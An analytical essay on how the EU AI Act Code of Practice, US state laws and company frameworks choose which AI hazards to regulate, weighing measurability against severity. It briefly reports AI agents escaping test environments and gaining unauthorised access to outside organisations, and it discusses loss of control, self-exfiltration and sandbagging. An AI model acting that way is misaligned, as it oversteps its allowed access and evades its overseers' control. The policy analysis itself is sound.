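The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on a model. The harm can be to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition requires novelty as well as severity, a harm that much weaker models already cause may not qualify, even if the total harm is large.

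The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory. That draft treated automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider.

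Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that month. They said that narrowing the law through a code of practice was "dangerous" and "undemocratic", and objected that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become voluntary. The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also argued that the draft had pushed fundamental rights aside. The Act's preamble supports the critics, since it mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

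The argument for the shorter list is that discrimination is not specific to advanced models. A simple CV-sorting program can discriminate, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover hiring tools. But thousands of products may be built on a single model and all inherit its bias, and the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027.

The final Code partly met the objection. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to draw on a longer list of examples when they look for systemic risks, including risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and discrimination. Each signatory decides whether any of these is systemic for its model, but must always assess the four named risks. The Commission may read the duty more broadly. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission described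 the risks that providers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

Measurability cannot explain this choice of risks. Researchers have published many tests for bias and far fewer for loss of control, yet the drafters demoted discrimination and kept loss of control on the compulsory list.

### What signatories must do about each risk

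For each systemic risk they identify, signatories gather outside information, test the model, work out how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it before going ahead with the model. They also send a report justifying the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

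These duties are the same for all four named risks, but the Code describes each risk differently, and a few provisions matter more for some risks than for others.

| Risk | What the Code describes | Provisions that matter most for it |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Making such weapons significantly easier to obtain or more harmful | Testers must draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could |
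| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated attacks significantly easier or more harmful | The same |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Testers must guard against deception by the model; companies must reduce the risk that it copies itself out of their systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | The description draws attention to long conversations and to influence that people cannot detect |

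The Code sets no numerical limit for any of the four. The drafters had decided this by March 2025, when they left key performance indicators out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), said not to expect any in the final version, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

The Code's text does not set firmer tests for the better-measured risks, but those risks probably get them in practice, because the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the state of the art is further advanced for some risks than for others. A company that tests hacking ability can run its model on a simulated network and see how far it gets. One that tests manipulation can measure whether a conversation changes volunteers' opinions, but it will struggle to show how the model would affect an election. Both companies could meet the requirement with evidence of very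 different quality.

The duty to draw out a model's full abilities can change a test result considerably. If a model completes a step in a cyberattack on 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate, but an attacker who can try five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' practice with this duty and records repeated attempts in CBRN tests and flexible limits on computing effort in cyber tests.

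The Code's most specific requirements concern the theft of models. They include encryption with at least 256-bit security, multi-factor authentication and a review of who has access at least every six months. A company's security must be able to stop attackers including a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, but an inspector can still start from a detailed list.

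This part of the Code fits the critics' pattern, because information security is an established field with methods people already know how to check. But the theft of a dangerous model is not a minor hazard, since a thief could remove its safeguards and use it for an attack.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also easy to check. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists them: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Severity alone probably did not set these deadlines, since a death has a longer one than a cybersecurity breach. One plausible reason is that a breach may still be spreading, while it can take longer to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

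### Where no good test exists

Signatories must define tiers of risk in advance and describe the precautions each would require. If tiers are unsuitable, the Code lets them use other criteria for most systemic risks, but not for the four named ones. Tiers for those four must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

A company without a good test for loss of control therefore has to use a proxy. It might set a tier at the ability to copy itself to an outside server in half of a model's attempts. That is testable, but people lose control of a model only if it also tends to act against their wishes. The Code allows companies to include such tendencies in a tier but doesn't require it. Basing tiers on ability is cautious in one way, because precautions start before anyone has to trust the model's behaviour. But it also lets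 a company build its tiers around whatever it already knows how to test.

The Code does not define "measurable" or supply any tiers. METR, which evaluates AI models, has written a template with sample wording, including a tier for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but notes that the Code does not prescribe it.

Other provisions are meant to compensate for weak tests. Companies must add a safety margin to allow for the limits of their evaluations. For example, if earlier tests had understated a model's success rate by up to 15 percentage points, the company above might act at 35% instead of 50%. Companies must also include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and they can draw on expert interviews, forecasts and records of past incidents. In the preamble, signatories recognise that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete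 assessment.

The final estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a cell in a risk matrix. This keeps a hazard in the assessment when nobody can put a number on it, but it brings back the problems with risk matrices that Cox described.

The risks with the weakest tests may also get the least independent checking. Signatories normally have to use qualified outside evaluators, but if they search early and find none, they can proceed without them as long as they allow for the extra uncertainty. Hacking experts are easier to find than people with years of experience testing whether an AI system could escape control, so this exception is more likely to apply to loss-of-control testing, the less developed field.

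A further exemption lets a company skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, and the company must have no other reason to expect greater danger. If the short test for manipulation is poor, an equal score is weak evidence that the new model is as safe, and the exemption depends mostly on what else the company knows about the two models.

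### The compute threshold

The Act needs some way to decide which models face these duties. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the threshold. Twice as much text would put it above.

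The case for the threshold is mostly practical. Developers plan their computing budgets before training starts, so they know early whether the rules will apply. Training with more computation has generally produced more capable models, and calculating the amount used costs much less than running a full set of safety tests. The threshold also spares small firms, few of which could afford a training run large enough to reach it.

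A fixed computing threshold is a flawed proxy for danger because computing gets cheaper, so ordinary models eventually cross it. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, so an equally dangerous model would escape the presumption. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers a question. A specialised biology model may need far less training than a chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen.

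The Act partly addresses these problems. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The chairs wanted a faster way to contest the presumption and asked the Commission to explore thresholds that reflect what a model can do.

The threshold works somewhat like the QT test for drugs, since exceeding it leads to closer examination rather than a ban. But unlike a lengthened QT interval, which indicates one particular danger through a mechanism doctors understand, a large number of training operations doesn't indicate any specific danger. The lawmakers chose a measurable quantity to decide which companies must look for severe hazards, and the drafters of the Code chose those hazards mostly on grounds other than measurability.

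### Deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a higher compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness of focusing on the largest models, but it requires less of the companies.

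New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Both bills use numbers to define the harm they are meant to prevent, as AI companies had already done. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) examined the first such company policy, which Anthropic published in 2023. OpenAI used similar figures in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

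| Document | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York's bill, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

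In each row, either kind of harm is enough to meet the definition. These definitions start from severity more plainly than anything in the EU's Code, but nobody can test a model against them before release. An official can count 50 deaths only after a disaster, so a developer has to judge beforehand whether its model could contribute to one.

Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its figures. Setting such a number means deciding the value of human life, and a company could argue for a higher number to keep its own model in a lower risk class. Anthropic's definition also covered only harm "directly caused" by a single model, so it would have missed an attack that combined two models, each safe alone, or a slow loss of trust in democratic institutions.

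California's SB 53 is broader on causation, since a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. But the harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with CBRN weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a model wrongly cost 100,000 job applicants $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but none of it would count. SB 53 therefore excludes many minor harms even when they add up to an enormous total, the opposite of what critics say safety standards do.

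Its duties are mostly about documents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers. It does not set a maximum level of risk or require approval before release, and the largest penalty is $1 million per violation.

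New York's bill originally banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, which has no such ban.

Officials can check whether a company published a plan much more easily than whether a risk was unreasonable, so measurability may have helped the disclosure rules survive. Politics is at least as good an explanation. AI companies and investors had fought SB 1047, and both governors were worried about driving the industry away. A ban on unreasonable risk would also have been enforceable, with some difficulty, because courts regularly decide what is reasonable in negligence cases.

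### What companies choose to track

SB 53 leaves a developer to choose the tests and thresholds in its framework, so the company's own selection of hazards matters a great deal. OpenAI published its criteria in 2025. A "tracked" category, the kind that can delay a release, had to meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
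- The harm is severe.
- The harm is new, in that people could not have caused it in the same way without advanced AI.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can put it right.

Three categories qualified for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put five others in a second group for further research: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on tests. It said these could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. This is the clearest case in AI of the mechanism that critics describe, because a severe hazard could lose its place on the main list because there was no test for it.

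The rule can reasonably be defended, because a promise to stop at a certain level of danger means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI also said it would keep working on tests for the second group. But no level of a hazard in that group automatically triggers precautions, so the company's protections are weakest for the hazards it understands least.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four categories in its 2023 framework. It said it would address the danger through rules on how its models behave and how customers use them, including limits on political campaigning. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain this decision well, because OpenAI had tested persuasion for years and in 2024 rated its GPT-4o model a "medium" risk based on those tests. The more likely reason is the condition that harm be immediate or irreversible, since propaganda usually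 works slowly.

Anthropic gave a reason closer to the critics' complaint. In its October 2024 policy, it acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability to persuade was not understood well enough.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people. The EU had published its Code two months earlier, which may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI and DeepMind had access to much the same science and reached opposite decisions within six months, so the difficulty of measuring manipulation cannot have settled the question by itself.

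All three companies signed the EU's Code, which limits their discretion. OpenAI cannot leave manipulation out of its assessment for the AI Office on the grounds that it no longer tracks persuasion. Outside the EU, much depends on whether a company has a framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for five of the eight developers it compared, and none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

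### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, far more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation. But the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had supported a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100.

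The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these questions covered protection against theft by people or AI, the access companies give outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

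The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It could have asked more companies about copyright than about systemic risk because the copyright duties apply to providers of general-purpose models at all levels of ability, while the systemic risk duties apply to only a few providers. The difference may also reflect a regulator starting with what it can check, since it is easy to see whether a company has published the required summary of its training data.

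Incidents soon drew attention to a hazard that is much harder to test for. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

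Lawyers doubt whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Code covers development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Act's scope leaves a gap around one of its four named risks.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

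## Does measurability predict coverage better than severity does?

A few hand-picked cases cannot settle whether measurability predicts coverage better than severity does. BP's managers tracked injury rates while leaks got worse, which supports the critics. But the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess loss of control, although nobody has a good test for it. A fair comparison needs ratings of many hazards, and three recent studies of AI each supply part of the data.

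### What public benchmarks test

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the Code's list of 13 model abilities and 9 tendencies. They searched five large developers' public reports for the most-used benchmarks, excluded tests of coding and mathematics, chose five of the rest, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, most of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. An AI model then labelled each question with any of the listed abilities and tendencies it tested.

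On average, 61.6% of the questions in a benchmark tested whether a model makes things up (hallucination) and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably, though a question could count in more than one category. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, the abilities most relevant to loss of control. Only 17 questions concerned CBRN weapons and 31 concerned hacking.

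The zero counts are probably close to correct. On a sample of 597 questions, the AI classifier found about three-quarters of the ability labels that human experts had assigned. If the benchmarks had contained three questions on evading oversight, the classifier would have missed all three only about 1% of the time, assuming it did as well on that subject as on others.

The large numbers are more suspect. About 89,000 of the hallucination labels went to MMLU questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. The classifier also labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests for a tendency to use abilities harmfully. It gave the hallucination label to the same number, so it may have applied both labels to most of the exam largely regardless of each question's content.

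When Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the Code's four named risks, harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of all questions and loss of control for 0.4%. Both figures overstate coverage. The first includes every question on hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions (0.3%) directly tested manipulation, persuasion or deception. Nearly all of the second comes from questions labelled "misalignment", most of which are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

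One social bias benchmark, BBQ, supplies 30% of all the questions and 96% of those on bias. Without it, the number of bias questions would fall from 56,249 to about 2,000. The total for a hazard therefore depends heavily on how many questions one team happened to write.

The researchers also left out specialised tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using biology tests from SecureBio, and companies commission confidential tests from outside evaluators. The zeros therefore show only that six well-known public benchmarks did not test for loss of control in 2025. Other tests may have covered it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that confidential tests do little for public accountability.

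*Bench-2-CoP* counts tests rather than rules, so it is better evidence of what people can measure than of what standards cover. As evidence of measurability, it confirms that the Code's drafters did not choose the compulsory risks by how easily people could test for them. But a company that relied on public benchmarks to comply would produce plenty of evidence on hallucination and none on escape. Its test plan could then favor measurable risks in the way the critics describe, even though the drafters avoided doing so in the Code.

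### What federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including executive orders, agency guidance and bills that never became law. An AI model scored how each document treated 24 risks. A document had "good coverage" of a risk if it set out explicit measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

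*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a related project, provides severity ratings for the same 24 risks. It surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

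The table gives the five risks with the highest scores, followed by three that federal documents mention often.

| Risk | Severity score (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Documents that mention it | Share of those with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 32.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 16.3% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 42.9% |
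| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 4.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 27.5% |
| Security of AI systems | Outside the top five | – | 332 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Outside the top five | – | 261 | 27.2% |
| Loss of privacy | Outside the top five | – | 184 | 26.1% |

Weapons and power centralisation have almost the same severity score, but five times as many documents mention weapons. Of those, 48 set out detailed measures, while only one document does so for power centralisation. An appendix to the mapping study appears to swap the descriptions of weapons and fraud, so the weapons figures may instead be 160 mentions and 38.8%, but the contrast with power centralisation would still be large.

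Measurability might explain this difference, but severity doesn't. Testers can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack in a simulated network, but they have no comparable test for whether AI is concentrating power in too few hands.

Many documents mention system security, robustness and privacy. Experts rated all three below the top five, and engineers have established ways to test at least parts of each. This fits the critics' account in one respect, but the coverage is shallow. A document that mentions weapons is about twice as likely to set out detailed measures as one that mentions system security. Lack of transparency is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, yet it has good coverage in 44.2% of the 163 documents that mention it.

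Breadth and depth often differ in this way. Across the 23 risks that at least one document mentions, the rank correlation between mentions and depth, calculated from the study's counts, is only about 0.4, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A study could therefore find that measurability predicts how often documents mention a hazard but not how much they say about it, or the reverse.

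### How far to trust the comparison

The severity scores are closer to a measure of risk than of severity in the ordinary sense. *Severity × Likelihood*, by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, explains that each score is an average of the five levels of harm, weighted by how likely the experts thought each one. The scores also compress enormous differences, as scores in risk matrices do. A hazard that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, such as a few dozen deaths, scores 3. So does a hazard that is equally likely to cause negligible harm or a catastrophe that could kill a million people.

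The severity levels cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech. Two experts could therefore give power centralisation the same score while thinking of quite different disasters. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in" may be far worse than a million deaths, yet both count as catastrophic.

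The experts are also specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap for all five risks in the table, so their exact order means little. The puzzle about power centralisation remains, because these problems would explain it only if the experts had overrated that risk far more than they overrated weapons.

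The study gives every document equal weight when measuring coverage. A section of a flood forecasting act that lists AI as a possible topic for a research fellowship counts as much as a major executive order. MIT also warns that the AI classifier tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only contain language about governance. This could inflate the measured coverage of some risks more than others. For instance, a bill that urges the United States to win the AI race might get credit for addressing the dangers of racing.

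Most of these documents are also not standards, and not every requirement in them had to be verifiable. Measurability could therefore have a large effect on standards even if it had little effect on federal documents.

### A comparison with six risks

The severity study gives exact scores in its main table for only the five most severe risks and shows the rest in charts. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could calculate a rank correlation between severity and coverage across all 24 risks. That would not show whether measurability predicts coverage better, because neither study rated measurability.

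The benchmark counts offer a rough substitute for six risks that have a fairly close match in both lists.

| Risk | Benchmark questions | Documents that mention it | Share with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 104,640 | 91 | 27.5% |
| Discrimination | 56,249 | 87 | 42.5% |
| Lack of robustness | 36,258 | 261 | 27.2% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 813 | 38 | 26.3% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 48 | 112 | 42.9% |
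| Interactions between AI agents | 0 | 9 | 11.1% |

Across the six risks, the rank correlation between the number of benchmark questions and the number of mentions is 0.37. This slightly supports the critics, but a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. Weapons don't fit the pattern, since they have almost no questions but more mentions than false information. The number of questions is also a poor guide to measurability, because one realistic hacking exercise may reveal more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions do.

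### A test that would settle it

A proper study would need three groups working separately. One would rate the severity of each hazard's harm, leaving probability aside. Another would rate how measurable each hazard was before drafting began. The third, without seeing either set of ratings, would score the breadth and depth of coverage in the finished standards. It would count mentions of a hazard and duties to consider it, as well as testable requirements.

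Twenty-four hazards would not be enough. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for a correlation *r* at

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

where *n* is the number of hazards. If a study of 24 hazards found a correlation of 0.4 between measurability and coverage, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.69. With 200 hazards, the range would narrow to between 0.28 and 0.51.

The researchers would also have to separate two qualities that tend to pull in opposite directions. Very severe harms are often rare, and rare harms are hard to measure. Suppose coverage has a correlation of 0.4 with measurability and only 0.1 with severity, while measurability and severity have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. A regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, gives these standardised weights:

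- for measurability, (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6
- for severity, (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.4

Severity looked almost irrelevant in the raw figures because the most severe hazards were also the hardest to test. Measurability still predicts coverage better in this example, but its advantage is much smaller than the raw gap between 0.4 and 0.1.

Adding cost, frequency, news coverage and existing law to the same regression would test the rival explanations. Researchers could also look for hazards that suddenly became easier to measure, perhaps because someone invented a cheap instrument. If measurability drives coverage, standards should cover those hazards more fully within a few years, even though the hazards are no more severe than before.

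### Law, money and politics

Hung and colleagues suggest that documents cover a risk more readily when it fits an established area of regulation. Drafters can copy definitions and procedures for hacking and data leaks from cybersecurity and privacy law. They have little to copy for harm caused by several AI agents acting together, which only nine documents mention. MIT adds that some topics have been part of policy debate for longer.

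This explanation fits weapons, privacy and discrimination well, but it can also account for the opposite result. The experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the documents mention it, while 392 mention public administration. Hung and colleagues point out that general financial laws, which their collection excludes, may already deal with some of the danger. So existing law might lead drafters either to write more about a hazard or to leave it out. To test the explanation, researchers would have to say beforehand which effect they expected.

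Measurability may also affect coverage partly through existing law. OSHA inherited many rules on ladders and few on cancer, perhaps because injuries from falls were much easier to trace. If so, a regression that controlled for existing law would understate the effect of measurability.

If industry influence explains thin coverage, coverage should be thin wherever a rule would cost powerful companies money, even when a good test exists. New York's hiring law fits this explanation, since lobbying helped keep age out of it. Power centralisation fits too, since the companies best able to lobby are among those whose power a rule might limit. But the EU's Code contains detailed and expensive security requirements, which counts against the explanation. Companies are also members of the EU's standards committee, but their membership doesn't show who got a particular clause removed. A testable clause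 that disappeared soon after companies objected to its cost would be stronger evidence.

Political disputes should change coverage suddenly, because an election can alter what an agency writes within months, while tests usually improve slowly. The Trump administration's instructions to NIST on diversity and climate fit this pattern. Researchers could look for it in the 684 documents, which span the end of the first Trump administration, all of Biden's and the first year of the second Trump administration. If bias had much better coverage under Biden than before or after, the quality of the tests could hardly be the reason.

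Disagreement may also explain why documents say so little about inequality, job losses and power. Hung and colleagues note that these subjects involve deciding who should gain and who should lose. Governments already publish unemployment figures, and competition authorities measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. So officials can measure much of the harm, but they struggle to show how much of it AI caused and who should answer for it. James Q. Wilson's argument about missing railings, that agencies prefer to address harms with an obvious cause, fits these cases better than measurability does.

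### Public attention and rare disasters

For the 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed 31 environmental problems by their effects on cancer, other illnesses, nature, and property and other interests. The agency put little effort into some high risks, including indoor radon, ozone depletion and global warming. It put a great deal into hazardous waste sites, although the staff rated their overall risk as medium or low. The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's estimates.

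Radon doesn't fit well with the idea that regulators prioritise hazards that are easy to measure. This radioactive gas seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer, and homeowners could test for it with an inexpensive kit. But the Environmental Protection Agency had little legal authority over the air inside homes, while Congress had given it a large programme for toxic waste after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Legal authority and public attention could both explain why the agency did less about radon than about toxic waste.

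A weakness of the comparison is that the EPA staff rated the risk that remained under existing controls. A well-funded problem could therefore have a low rating because the spending had reduced the risk, and cutting its budget to match the rating might raise the risk again.

Attention also affects experts. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their three greatest concerns, over-reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity. It is mentioned in 82 federal documents, while only 41 mention AI's effect on people's shared sense of reality, one of the experts' top five concerns. So even experts' concerns don't reliably predict which risks the documents cover. A better test of attention's effect would compare news coverage or opinion polls with rules written a year or two later.

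In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener gives a different explanation for why severe harms get too little attention. People judge danger by what they remember, so they neglect a catastrophe that has never happened. They feel less for a million victims than for one person they can picture. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company if the disaster would also destroy the company or the courts.

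If Wiener is right, we would expect governments to neglect unprecedented disasters even when they can measure the danger, and to act quickly after something terrible happens. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this pattern, as does the White House's sudden interest in unexpected access after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications. NIST's decision to cover CBRN weapons fits less well, because studies at the time had found that language models gave attackers little help. Wiener could reply that people remember nerve gas and atomic bombs, whether or not AI was involved.

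### Disagreement and everyday harm

Committees may also say little about a severe hazard because their members disagree about how severe it is. If so, the hazards experts disagree about most should get the least coverage. Saeri and colleagues found particular disagreement about power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals and the welfare of AI systems. No federal document mentions the welfare of AI systems, and few mention power centralisation or AI pursuing its own goals. But 123 mention dangerous capabilities, and 40 of those cover them well. Disagreement may still matter more in a standards committee, which needs consensus, than in Congress, where any member can introduce a bill.

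Perhaps standards should address frequent harms first. Fraud, leaked data and unreliable software hurt people every day, and a regulator can see within a year or two whether a new rule has helped. A rule against an unprecedented catastrophe may cost a lot without anyone learning whether it was needed.

The experts' figures show how this could be reasonable even for someone who takes catastrophe seriously. In planning the survey, Saeri and colleagues found that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, or over $50 billion in five years. The experts put the chance of a weapons or cyberattack catastrophe in that time at 21%. If it cost $100 billion, the minimum that counts as catastrophic, the expected loss would be $21 billion, less than half the cost of those existing risks. If it cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $210 billion and the ranking would reverse. The right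 priority therefore depends on how costly the worst events would be.

If standards put frequent harms first, they should cover fraud, privacy and robustness well, and all three do get a fair amount of coverage. But frequency does not predict the detailed measures against weapons. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of measurability, because a harm that happens every week produces data that can be used to measure it. The most useful cases for separating the two are frequent harms that lack a good test and rare harms that have one.

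### Where the explanations disagree

The next table sets out what coverage each hazard should have if rules followed one quality alone.

| Hazard | If measurability decides | If severity decides | If frequency decides | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that cause torsade de pointes | Detailed | Detailed | Thin | Detailed |
| AI help with weapons and cyberattacks | Thin for weapons, detailed for hacking | Detailed | Thin for weapons, detailed for hacking | Detailed |
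| AI-driven power centralisation | Thin | Detailed | Unclear | Thin |
| Over-reliance on AI | Thin | Thin | Detailed | In between |
| Environmental harm from AI | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Thin |
| Radon in American homes in 1987 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Thin |

Regulators wrote a detailed guideline for torsade de pointes, a rare heart arrhythmia, which is evidence against the idea that standards cover hazards because they are common. The case doesn't show whether measurability or severity predicts coverage better, because torsade can be fatal and the QT interval gives a measurable warning of it.

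All three fail most clearly on environmental harm. A data centre's meter records its electricity use every hour, and the experts put the chance of an environmental catastrophe from AI at 12% even if governments and companies took practical precautions, though perhaps only a few dozen experts knew the subject well enough to rate it. Yet only 38 of the 684 documents mention this harm, and two have good coverage of it. General environmental law may cover some of what the documents leave out. The cost to industry and the political argument over climate change are also plausible reasons for the omission.

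Weapons and power centralisation are the most useful pair for comparing measurability with severity. Weapons have more detailed rules, and neither factor explains why. If severity decided coverage, both would have detailed rules. If measurability did, the rules on biological weapons would be almost as thin as those on power, since nobody can run a realistic test of whether a model would help to kill thousands of people. A clearer difference is that governments already have treaties, criminal laws and agencies devoted to weapons, and almost nobody defends a terrorist's right to build them. A rule to limit the power of AI companies would need a new legal basis, and some of the richest companies in the world would have reason to oppose it.

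## Can severe hazards be regulated without measuring them?

When nobody can test for a severe hazard, regulators can still require more careful engineering, or make the developer argue that the system is safe enough. Aviation and the car industry require more careful engineering where a failure would be worse. Offshore oil operators in Britain must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. Some AI companies now publish similar arguments about their models.

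### Aviation's severity classes

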